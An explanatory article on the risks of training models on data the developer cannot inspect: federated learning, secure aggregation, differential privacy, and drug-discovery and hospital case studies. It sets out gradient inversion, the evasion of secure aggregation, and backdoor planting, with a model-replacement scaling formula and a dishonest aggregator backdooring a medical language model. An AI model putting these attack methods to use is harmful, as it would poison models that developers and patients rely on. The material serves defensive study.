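# Security risks of training on data that cannot be inspected

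## What does it mean to train on data the developer cannot read?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals, banks or government offices. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. A central server, called the aggregator, combines the changes into a new version. The developer usually runs the aggregator and ends up with a model trained on records that nobody on its staff has read.

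McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method under the name federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. People type messages, passwords and web addresses into their phones that they would rather not upload, and the way they write there differs a good deal from Wikipedia and other text a developer can collect openly.

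The arrangement protects the contributors from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from looking at the training data, which is the most obvious way to find bad data. The other checks available depend on the system. Some developers can still examine what each contributor sends. Others see only a total, sometimes with random noise added, or see nothing until a finished model comes out of a sealed computing environment.

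### Parameters, gradients and updates

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A phone keyboard model may have a few million parameters, while a large language model has billions. Training requires examples, such as sentences with the last word missing, and a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, called the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step does the same with other examples.

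Suppose a parameter is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01. One step lowers it to 0.48. If the contributor trains for another fifty steps and the parameter finishes at 0.46, the total change is −0.04. The update is the list of these changes, one for every parameter. In some systems, the contributor instead sends the gradient of a single step, and the aggregator multiplies it by the step size.

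### One round of federated averaging

Training goes in rounds. The aggregator picks some contributors at random and sends them the current parameters. Each contributor trains on its own data, usually for many steps, and returns its update. The aggregator averages the updates, with more weight for contributors who have more data, and adds the average to the old model:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δwₖ(t)

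Here w(t) is the full list of parameters in round t, Δwₖ(t) is the update from contributor k, nₖ is the number of examples that contributor k trained on, and n is the total number of examples in the round. Wei, Huang and colleagues write the rule this way in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2025). McMahan and colleagues average the contributors' new models directly, which gives the same answer because the weights nₖ/n add to one.

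If a parameter is 0.50 and three contributors with 100, 300 and 600 examples compute updates of +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, the average weighted by number of examples is 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.028, so the parameter moves to 0.528.

The many local steps save bandwidth. Phones upload slowly, and McMahan and colleagues found that letting each phone train for longer before it reported cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Every phone has to begin a round with the same model, because averaging networks that started from different random parameters gives poor results. Averaging works surprisingly well from a shared start. When the same researchers trained two digit-recognising networks this way on 600 images each, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

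*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives typical sizes for real deployments, drawn from a survey. They have 100,000 to 10 million contributors in total, of whom 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and they run for 500 to 10,000 rounds. At that scale the developer knows very little about who the contributors are.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by changing the examples it learns from. A contributor might relabel some pictures, or mix doctored sentences with real ones, and then train on the result as usual.

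Model poisoning means corrupting a model by sending a made-up update. An update is only a list of numbers, so it need not be computed from any data.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. For example, a model that reads medical scans could do well on every ordinary scan but report "healthy" whenever the trigger, a small bright square, appears in one corner.

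Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks meant to ruin a model from targeted attacks, in which the model errs only on manipulated inputs and stays highly accurate on all others. A developer will notice a ruined model because its test scores collapse. A model backdoored by a targeted attack passes the same tests, so it matters a great deal what else the developer can inspect.

### When the developer sees every update

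In plain federated learning, the aggregator receives each update separately and knows who sent it, but the data stays with the contributor. The developer therefore cannot read the examples, correct the labels, remove duplicates or search for a suspicious phrase. If the finished model behaves strangely, nobody can trace the behaviour to the record that caused it. Without the data, the developer also cannot repeat a contributor's training to check that it produces the same update. It cannot even count the examples, so it has to trust the contributor to report nₖ in the formula correctly. *GShield* (2025) describes how hard it is for a server to verify any single update when it cannot see the data or the local training, and proposes a defence of the same name.

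The developer can still measure each update's size and direction, compare it with the others, check its effect on a test set before accepting it, and exclude a contributor whose updates keep doing damage.

Honest contributors mostly don't resemble one another, which weakens these checks. McMahan and colleagues treated this variation as a defining property of the setting, because the data on one person's phone reflects that person's habits and does not represent the population. Such data is usually called heterogeneous. A hospital that treats only children, or a phone whose owner writes in Welsh, sends an unusual update for a legitimate reason, and the developer often wants these contributors' data most.

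### Why contributors hide their updates as well

An update is computed from the data, and sometimes an aggregator can recover the data from the update. In the simplest case, a single unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. The gradient for each weight is the matching input times a common factor, and the gradient for the constant is that factor. An aggregator that receives gradients of 0.6 and 1.5 for the two weights and 0.3 for the constant can divide the first two by the third to get the contributor's inputs, 2 and 5.

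Text can leak in an even simpler way. McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that when a simple model has separate parameters for each word, only the words in the data get a non-zero gradient, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the user typed. They expected the summed gradients of larger networks to be harder to attack, but not safe.

The general technique is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from a gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that it works on images and text. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and measures the squared distance to the real gradient, ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖². The attacker then adjusts the noise step by step to reduce that distance. As the two gradients converge, the noise approaches the real training example. On BERT, an early language model, three sentences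 from a conference website became almost fully readable within 30 iterations.

Adding enough noise to the gradient stops this attack but makes the model less accurate. In an image-recognition test by Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 hid the pictures but cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. With a variance of 0.001, the pictures were still recognisable.

Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to real systems. Zhu and colleagues used untrained networks and altered the architecture to suit the attack. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examined image classification and object detection under more realistic conditions, with an honest-but-curious aggregator, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. It concluded that this kind of optimisation is unlikely to reconstruct images in modern,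 performance-tuned systems, even from a gradient computed on one image.

For text, however, evidence suggests that an attacker can recover training data from gradients. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Each token (a word or piece of a word) enters a layer of the model as a list of numbers, and the gradient of that layer's weights is built from combinations of those lists. When a batch has few tokens, the combinations occupy only a small part of the space of possible lists, and the attacker can search for tokens whose lists lie in that part. On a batch of four sequences of 16 tokens each, the attack scored 99.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many tokens two texts share.

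Kalikman and colleagues then added noise up to a standard deviation of 0.001, which hardly affected the model's accuracy in their fine-tuning test. The score fell to 71.1 for a single sequence, 38.1 for two and 19.4 for eight. Common words may account for much of a score near 20. The method also stops working when the number of tokens in the batch approaches the width of the layer, because the slice then fills the whole space. The target was the gradient of one batch, whereas a federated-averaging update combines many steps.

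Other researchers are working on those limits. *SOMP* (2026) recovers text from gradients that combine several examples, and improves most on earlier attacks when sequences are long and batches are larger. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate leakage over many rounds. Leakage is well established for small batches of text but doubtful for photographs in modern systems. A hospital cannot easily know where its own records fall between those cases, so it can reasonably refuse to show its updates to anyone.

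### When the developer sees only the sum

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a cryptographic protocol based on this fact, called secure aggregation, which lets the aggregator see the total but no individual update. The total can reveal that somebody typed a certain word, but not who typed it.

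Contributors mask their updates with random numbers that cancel when the updates are summed. For example, three contributors, A, B and C, might have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called the mask, which is 7 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 4 for A and C. In each pair, one contributor adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Contributor | Update | Masks | Value sent |
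|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 +4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | −7 +3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −3 −4 | −8 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The aggregator receives 13, 1 and −8 and adds them to get 6, the true total. Depending on the masks, A's 13 could have come from an update of 2, 12 or −40, so the aggregator cannot tell which it was.

Real protocols do this modulo a large number R, so values wrap round like the hours on a clock. With R = 100, C would send 92 instead of −8, and the total of 106 would wrap round to 6. With ordinary numbers and masks of limited size, a very large masked value would suggest a large update. Wrapping prevents this if the masks are drawn evenly from the whole range, because every value from 0 to R − 1 is then equally likely whatever the update was. R must be big enough that the true total never wraps, which means about 67 million for 1,024 contributors with 16-bit values.

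The masks fail to cancel when a phone loses its connection. If C disappears after the pairs have agreed on their masks, the aggregator holds 13 + 1 = 14, although A and B sum to 7. The extra 7 is the sum of the two masks that C should have removed. Bonawitz and colleagues let each contributor split its secret into pieces and give them to the others beforehand, so that if enough contributors remain, they can reconstruct C's masks. But if C was only slow, and its −8 arrives after the aggregator has learned C's masks, the aggregator can add 7 and read C's actual value, −1. Each contributor therefore adds a second, private mask, and the remaining contributors reveal either C's shared masks or its private one, never both.

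The overhead is moderate. Contributors agree on short seeds and expand them into long lists of random numbers, which keeps the messages small. For 1,024 contributors and about a million values each, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that the protocol would use 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates openly. Dropouts add much more work for the server. In their prototype with 1,000 contributors and 100,000 values each, the server's computing time rose from about 5 seconds to almost 7 minutes when 30% of contributors dropped out. Ma and colleagues later removed the need to set up fresh secrets every round, and trained a small image model in about 40 minutes, compared with roughly three and a half hours using an earlier protocol.

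Under secure aggregation, the developer can no longer measure a single update, compare one contributor with another, test a suspicious update by itself or leave one out. *CQSA* (2026) describes the server as unable to see individual updates and therefore limited in its ability to detect bad ones. If B doubles its update from 5 to 10, the total becomes 11 instead of 6, and nothing about 11 looks wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues gave doubling as an example of a deviation that is hard to detect, and said that their protocol does not verify whether inputs are well formed. Ma and colleagues put backdoored inputs outside the scope of their system and said that, as far as they knew, strong guarantees against malicious inputs remained an open problem.

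The combined model can still be tested. In the defence proposed in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), selected contributors run the current model on their own data and report the loss, and the aggregator uses the reports to adjust its trust in those who took part in the previous round. This can catch an attack that makes the model worse. It is a weak test for a backdoor, because honest contributors have no examples of the trigger and dishonest ones can report any loss. If a round does go bad, everyone who took part in it is suspect, which may mean thousands of phones.

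### What a dishonest aggregator can still do

The masks protect contributors against an aggregator that only reads what it receives, but much less against one that also chooses what to send. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, noticed that every update depends on the model the contributor received at the start of the round. A dishonest aggregator can send the genuine model to its target and send everybody else a tampered one whose parameters are chosen to make the gradient zero during training.

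Suppose A is the target in the example above. B and C have updates of zero, so with the same masks they send −4 and −7, while A sends 13 as before. The total is 2, which is A's update, so the aggregator has learned it without breaking the cryptography. The attack works with any number of contributors and needs no prior knowledge about their data. In a second, stealthier version by Pasquini and colleagues, the aggregator tampers with the gradients of a tiny set of parameters, perhaps two out of millions, and uses them to learn whether the target's data has some chosen property.

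This attack relies on contributors assuming that they all start from the same model. They could block it by confirming that they had all received identical parameters, but this check would not stop an aggregator from misusing the sum of their honest updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that summed gradients from a federated language model still carried enough information about the contributors' data for a malicious server to build a poisoned update. Standard secure aggregation also leaves the server free to alter the final model. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes less noticeable attacks, such as dropping honest updates, skewing the weights, or favouring updates from colluding contributors. A developer that runs its own aggregator has no reason to attack itself, but one that relies on a partner or cloud company must treat the aggregator as a possible source of backdoors.

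### When the sum has noise in it

Even an honest total can reveal something about one person, if that person's data was unusual enough. Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one record or contributor can change the result. In its standard form, take two groups of contributors, D and D′, that are identical except for one member, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results,

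Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, including one contributor's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from that allowance. With ε = 8, the limit rises to a factor of almost 3,000, so the formula alone guarantees very little.

Developers reach such a limit by clipping updates and then adding noise. Clipping scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a set maximum. If the maximum in the example is 3, B's 5 shrinks to 3, and the total becomes 4. Random noise large enough to cover a contribution of 3 might then turn the 4 into 2.4. This noise makes the total useless with three contributors but matters far less with 5,000, because the noise needed to hide one contributor stays the same while the total grows. Wei and colleagues describe choosing the right amount of noise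 as a key challenge, since too little leaves the data exposed and too much harms the model.

The noise hides the exact total from the developer only if it is added before the developer receives the total, for instance if each contributor adds a small share of noise to its update before masking it. The developer then also can't use any method that relies on detecting one contributor's effect on the result, such as running a round with and without a suspect and comparing the two models. Differential privacy guarantees that this comparison will show almost nothing, whether or not the contributor is honest. The guarantee weakens as more contributors act together, so a large group of attackers can still have a detectable effect. Clipping also helps the developer, because it limits how far any one attacker can shift the total.

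### When only the finished model comes out

In the most closed arrangement, the whole training run takes place in a sealed environment such as a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. Contributors send in their data or updates, and a trained model comes out. The developer sees neither the individual updates nor their totals.

The developer therefore loses the history of the run. With secure aggregation, a developer can at least test the model after every round, notice that something changed between rounds 212 and 213, go back to the earlier version, and continue without the contributors who took part in the later round. Here the developer has no intermediate versions to go back to, unless somebody arranged in advance for the environment to release them.

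A sealed environment has one advantage over secure aggregation, which is that code inside it can examine every update, or even every record, and reject some of them without showing anyone the data. But the developer has to write those checks before training starts. If it later learns about a kind of poison it had not thought of, it cannot go back and search the data for it, and can only test the model itself.

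## Why do developers want such data, and what has it been worth?

Most developers would rather train on data they can read. They settle for data they can't read when a field has little public data and the owners of the rest won't share it. Privacy law may forbid sharing it, a government may have classified it, a company may have promised users that their data would stay on their phones, or the data may be valuable only as long as competitors don't have it.

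### Patient records

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation limits who may process hospital records and for what purpose, and each hospital adds its own policies and contracts. Deutsche Telekom says these requirements can make a study across several hospitals complex and slow to set up. To avoid these difficulties, its subsidiary T-Systems now offers a service with Apheris, a Berlin company that runs federated networks. The hospitals train on their own premises, and Apheris runs the aggregator in a T-Systems cloud in Germany. Apheris says one such healthcare network connects several hospitals and covers more than 50,000 patients, with scans as well as health records.

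It is far less clear how much the models have improved. Deutsche Telekom cites a 2025 feasibility study in which researchers worked on outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in 512 MRI cases from three clinical institutions without moving the images. Such a study can show that training this way is technically possible, but Deutsche Telekom gives no figure for how the resulting model compared with one that a single clinic could have trained alone.

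A larger American network, the Cancer AI Alliance, uses federated learning on de-identified records from more than a million patients. Dana-Farber, a member cancer centre in Boston, says the aims of the first projects include predicting how patients will respond to treatment and analysing trends in rare cancers. Rare cancers are a good reason for hospitals to work together, since any one hospital may see only a handful of cases a year. But these aims don't yet show what the data is worth to a developer.

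### Classified files

Governments classify data that would help an adversary, so most of a commercial developer's staff can't see it. In 2026, the US Department of War was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on such data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review. Some commercial models already run in classified settings, but they only answer questions there, without learning from the secret material. Under the plan, the department would put a copy of a model and the data together in an accredited data centre and keep ownership of the data. The department intended to test the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

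The company's employees would see the classified data only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department's own analysts could presumably search it for signs of tampering, whereas a developer whose data sits on millions of phones has nobody who can do that.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. The hoped-for benefit is more accurate and detailed answers, for instance about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of. Nobody could measure that benefit while the plan was under discussion. Engadget also reported a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information from it that their clearance doesn't cover.

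Neither account mentions poisoning, which is a separate danger. Intelligence files contain much material from adversaries, such as intercepted messages, and an adversary who expected a model to learn from its messages might write some for that purpose.

### What people type on their phones

The maker of a phone keyboard could in principle collect everything its users type, but a promise not to would restrict it about as firmly as a law. McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging with this case in mind, and Google said in 2017 that it was testing the method in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. The following year, Google's researchers reported that a next-word model trained on phones did slightly better with real users than the same kind of network trained on text held on servers. By 2023, Google had decided to require differential privacy for new neural language models in Gboard.

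The gain was small partly because the developer had a decent substitute in server text, which differs somewhat from what people type on phones but is in the same language. Closed data should be worth more when no open data resembles it.

### Trade secrets in drug discovery

Publishers guard their text for commercial reasons, and some projects try to accommodate them. One is FlexOlmo, a language model made of modules that different owners can train on their own documents. The value of such data has been better measured in drug discovery.

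Almost all modern drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, and chemists call the attaching molecule a ligand. A co-folding model predicts the three-dimensional shape of the protein and the ligand together, so a chemist can see where a candidate drug would sit and what it would touch. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. OpenFold3 is an open reproduction by academic researchers, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University.

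These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 experimentally determined structures. Few of them are much use for this purpose. Apheris reports in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, and that only about 3,000 of those entered the archive after the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data. Drug companies have built up large collections of their own over decades, because they routinely determine how their candidate molecules bind. They keep these structures secret because a structure can reveal both the compound and the target a company is working on.

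Public tests don't reveal the shortage. On one of them, PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct position, and Boltz-2, a competing open model, does about as well. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) On structures from drug companies' own projects, Boltz-2's score was about 36.5%. 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a possible explanation. Researchers at the University of Basel altered the inputs to co-folding models in ways that should matter physically, and the predictions hardly changed. They concluded that the models had largely memorised their training data.

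### How five companies trained OpenFold3

The AISB Network is a group of nine drug companies, and Apheris runs its federated training. Apheris (2025) announced in March that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would tune OpenFold3 on their private structures. Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). Together they used 20,167 structures for training, several thousand from each company, which roughly tripled the amount of drug-related data available to the model.

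Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the five companies trained the model by federated averaging. Each company used 16 high-end graphics processors, 80 in all, for close to a month. In each round, a company trained its copy of the model for ten steps, each based on eight batches of data, and then sent an update of about 2 gigabytes to the aggregator. The aggregator waited for all five updates before combining them and starting the next round. Apheris chose this synchronous method so that all five companies would contribute equally and a company with faster machines would not pull the model towards its own data.

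The partners held back another 1,056 private structures as a test. They used two measures. One compares distances between atoms where the protein and ligand meet with the distances in the experimental structure, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A prediction counts as high quality at 0.8 or above. The other measures how far the ligand is from its true position, after lining up the predicted and real binding sites:

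RMSD = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ dᵢ² )

Here N is the number of atoms in the ligand, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i. If three atoms of a four-atom ligand are 1 ångström off and the fourth is 3 ångströms off, the result is √(12/4), or about 1.7 ångströms. That is below the 2-ångström limit, so the prediction counts as correct even though one atom is clearly in the wrong place.

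Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after tuning, and 网易 adds those for Boltz-2:

| Model | High-quality interface | Ligand within 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after federated tuning | 52.1% | 46.8% |

On the first measure, the number of good predictions rose from about 376 to 550 of the 1,056. This is a large improvement for a month of training, but the model still misplaces the ligand nearly half the time. The tuned model also improved at predicting how proteins join together, which it had not been trained to do. On 443 test structures containing several joined proteins, 62.6% of its predictions at the joins were good, compared with about 40% for public models.

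### How much of the gain came from sharing?

The federated model was tuned on newer public data as well as the private structures, so the researchers trained a control model to separate their effects. The control started from the same version of OpenFold3 and used public structures up to November 2025 but no private ones. NetEase (网易) reports that the control did clearly worse than the federated model, which is good evidence that the private data caused much of the gain.

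A company deciding whether to join needs to compare the federated model with one it could make alone by tuning OpenFold3 on its own structures. No other company could tamper with that model, and the benefit of joining is only the improvement over it. Apheris says that the federated model beat every model tuned on one partner's data, but gives no figures for those models on the same page. Sharing added two points if the best of them scored 50%, but twelve if it scored 40%. A company would want to know the size of the gain before accepting updates from four competitors.

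Another reason for caution is that the test structures came from the same five companies as the training data. The partners chose test projects unlikely to appear in another company's training set, which guards against some overlap, but the model may still do better on the kinds of chemistry these companies favour than on a sixth company's. According to 网易, the partners had also not tried the model on public benchmarks or compared it with the latest generation of systems, so it is uncertain where it ranks among the best models.

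Outsiders can't settle these questions for themselves. Ewen Callaway reported the results in *Nature* on 14 September 2026, and the Russian business magazine Инк noted that the work had not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers could not freely test the model. Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold*, quoting an earlier *Nature* article, says that the consortium had no plans to release its model beyond the member companies. Most of the published detail comes from Apheris, which sells federated training and benefits if the method looks successful.

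Gabriele Corso, chief executive of the competing company behind Boltz-2, told reporters that his team had also seen clear improvements when it tuned models on drug companies' private data. He too has a business interest in such work, but he has no interest in promoting Apheris. The gain is probably real, but it is much less certain how large it would be elsewhere.

### How the companies checked data they could not show each other

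Each company had prepared its structures with its own file formats, names and annotations. NetEase calls aligning these the hardest part of the training. If one company had labelled atoms differently, the model would have learned from contradictory examples, and nobody outside that company could have opened the files to find out why.

Apheris says central inspection was not an option, so it and the partners agreed in advance on a shared specification for the format, how to process the structures, which ones to include and what quality they had to reach. Each company then ran the checks on its own data inside its own systems. The partners also agreed on a standard way to split training data from test data blind, so that one company's test would not contain what another had trained on. They did trial runs to find problems, and when something didn't fit, they discussed it and evaluated the model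 at each site.

These checks work well for catching honest mistakes. A corrupted file fails validation, and a fix that one company finds can help the others. The checks are much weaker against a dishonest contributor, because the company that owns the data also runs the validation and reports the outcome. It could pass every check with real structures and then train on something else, or alter its update. Even when validation is run and reported honestly, a carefully altered structure could pass checks for plausible bond lengths and complete metadata while showing the ligand in a false position.

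### From shapes to binding strength

The network has begun a second project. On 22 September 2026, Apheris announced AISB Bind, in which AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will train a model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target protein. Teams currently have to make the molecule and test it, which is slow and expensive. Training was due to start the same month, and Apheris expects the final models in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

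The partners are contributing structures, measurements of binding strength, and results from high-throughput screening, in which machines test very large numbers of molecules against a target. The screening data contains many confirmed failures, which training sets seldom include on such a scale. These failures should help the model distinguish molecules that bind from those that don't.

This data may be harder to check than the structures were. A structure must be geometrically possible, so some errors are visible in the file itself. A screening result may record little more than that a molecule did not bind to a protein, and the only sure way to catch a false one is to repeat the experiment. Apheris also says the network combines these measurements without manually harmonising them across partners, using methods that preserve the context of each test. This saves a great deal of work, but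 it also gives scientists from different companies fewer chances to discuss the data and notice something odd, although each company may still validate its own records.

### Where the gains were small or costly

Ten drug companies had already tried federated learning in the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with European funding. They used more than 2.6 billion data points, covering over 21 million molecules, to train a model to predict the biological activity of small molecules. All ten saw some improvement, but according to 网易 the industry generally regards the gains as modest. AISB got a much larger improvement from 20,167 structures, so a developer can't estimate the value of closed data from its volume. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and 网易 attributes the difference to better base models, more mature software and improved federated algorithms.

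Differences between sites can also limit the benefit. NVIDIA's *Training Federated AI Models to Predict Protein Properties*, a vendor tutorial, demonstrates the method on a simpler task, predicting where in a cell a protein is found. With data that differed from site to site, models trained locally reached an average accuracy of 78.8%, and the federated model reached 81.7%. Whether a gain of under three percentage points justifies accepting updates from strangers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

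In principle, federated training can work as well as training on data collected in one place. Apheris reports that in its trials with OpenFold3 and Boltz-1, an earlier version of Boltz-2, federated learning could match centralised training with the right set-up. Noise added for privacy can make the results worse, as it did in the image test by Zhu and colleagues. Apheris calls the aggregation in the OpenFold3 run privacy-preserving, but its account mentions neither added noise nor secure aggregation. The 52.1% therefore does not show how much the same data would help under strict differential privacy.

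Coordination also takes time. Five security departments had to approve the software, and the companies had to reserve their computers for the same month. If one site could not run, everyone waited. In an example from Apheris, four companies finish a round in two minutes and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer. Over 500 rounds, this adds more than three hours in which most of the processors are idle. In preparatory tests, the engineers found a software fault that used up more memory with every round and would eventually have stopped the run. Apheris advertises that the project took under ten weeks from the first federated training run to a finished model, but almost eighteen months passed between the first announcement and the published results. Later projects should be quicker, since the approvals and software already exist.

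Some developers may be able to avoid the problem by producing new data. OpenBind, a British-led project that started in June 2025, aims to determine more than 500,000 protein-ligand structures in five years and publish all of them. It released its first data and model in August 2026. Half a million structures would be about 25 times as many as the five companies used, and anyone could inspect them. The target is ambitious, and public structures may never cover the unusual compounds that companies keep private. But if OpenBind comes close to its target, the case for training on secret structures will be weaker.

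### Did anyone test for poisoning?

The AISB partners attacked their own model to test for leaks. They tried to reconstruct training data from it, and they tried membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. According to 网易, they found no leak that an attacker could exploit. The researchers added that an attacker would need a compound's complete experimental structure to confirm it was in the training set, and would therefore learn almost nothing. This slightly understates the risk, because a rival that had determined the same structure itself might be very interested to learn that another company was working on the compound.

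These tests protect the contributors' secrets. A test for poisoning would check whether one contributor could make the model give wrong answers to the others, for instance by rating a certain family of molecules as poor candidates. Apheris describes no such test in its accounts of the OpenFold3 project, nor does NetEase, nor does Deutsche Telekom for the hospital network. The partners may have run tests that they didn't publish, but I found no public measurement of the poisoning risk to compare with the 16.5-point gain.

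The companies had some reasons not to worry. There were only five, they knew one another and had signed contracts, and all of them wanted to use the result. Each could also test the model on its own private structures before relying on it, which would expose any general loss of accuracy, though probably not a backdoor. However, each company supplied about a fifth of every average, a far larger share than a single phone supplies in a round with thousands of others.

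Members of other networks have less reason to trust each other. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, launched in September 2025, gives small biotechnology companies free use of 18 models trained on Lilly's proprietary data, and in return they must contribute their own data. Lilly can choose which companies to admit, but it will know less about a start-up than AbbVie knows about Johnson & Johnson.

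## How can a contributor plant a backdoor?

A malicious contributor can plant a backdoor, and an honest one can do it by accident if somebody else has poisoned its data. A dishonest aggregator can plant one without any contributor's help. These attackers control different things, so a check that stops one may not stop another.

### Who controls what

A malicious contributor runs the training software on its own machine. According to Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker can therefore change its examples, train in any way it likes, alter the numbers in its update, and do all of this differently in each round. It can't change how the aggregator combines updates or how honest contributors train. An attacker might control a few phones through malware. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, imagine a company that installs altered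 software on its employees' phones so that a shared keyboard model learns to complete a competitor's name with an accusation of theft.

An honest contributor can plant a backdoor unknowingly, by training as agreed on data that an attacker has poisoned. The attacker controls only some of the examples, and usually can't see the current model or know when the contributor will take part. *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that photograph road signs, which anybody can put a sticker on. A hospital could also introduce poisoned data by adding a tampered public dataset to its own records.

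A dishonest aggregator can alter the finished model after all honest training is over, so no later update weakens the backdoor. Its difficulty is that it has no data like the contributors'. *When the Aggregator Cheats* measures how much this matters, using a medical question-answering model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the finished model on 200 more examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger and an advertisement for a clinic. They compared three sources for the examples by the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted:

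| Source of the examples | Attack success rate | Quality of ordinary answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 7.69 |
| Written by another language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The contributors' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only the contributors' own data produced a backdoor that worked and left ordinary answers nearly as good as before. The aggregator can approximate that data by gradient inversion, which recovers words from some of the gradients. The aggregator then has a language model turn the words into complete questions and answers, and adds the trigger and the advertisement to some of these. Inverting 5% to 20% of the gradients was enough for an attack success rate near 100%, with very little harm to ordinary answers.

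### Replacing the whole model

A contributor who follows the rules has little influence on the model. If a round has 100 contributors with equal weight and one of them changes a parameter by 1, that moves the average by only 0.01. Averaging therefore removes most of the effect of an attacker who only trains on poisoned examples. But the averaging formula does not limit the size of an update.

Let K be the number of contributors in the round, all with equal weight. The attacker wants the parameter to change by d, and the updates from everybody else add up to S. If the attacker sends a, the average is (a + S)/K. Setting this equal to d gives

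a = K·d − S

The attacker doesn't know S but can usually ignore it late in training. The model already fits most of the data by then, so honest updates are small and tend to cancel out. With 100 contributors and a desired shift of 1, the attacker can send K·d = 100. Even if the other 99 contributors all sent 0.02, S would be 1.98 and the parameter would move by 1.0198 instead of 1.

The same calculation works for all the parameters at once. The attacker trains its own model, X, to do the ordinary task well and also contain the backdoor. It subtracts the current model w, multiplies the difference by K, and sends the result. The new model is then approximately

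w + (1/K) · K(X − w) = X

Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. Everybody took part in the round, but the outcome is one contributor's model.

If the aggregator weights updates by number of examples, the attacker multiplies its update by the total number of examples divided by the number it holds. With 250 examples out of 25,000, the factor is again 100. The attacker could also claim to have more examples than it does, since the aggregator can't count them. This can raise the update's weight towards 1 but never above it, whereas the attacker can multiply the update by any factor.

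Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues point out in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that replacement requires a nearly finished model and almost perfect knowledge of numbers such as K. The attacker can probably succeed with less precise knowledge, because multiplying by too little still replaces part of the model, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured high attack success rates with smaller factors. Secure aggregation also helps the attacker by hiding the factor of 100 inside the sum.

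### What the first experiments found

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested replacement on systems that mostly accepted updates of any size. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what later attackers were trying to improve.

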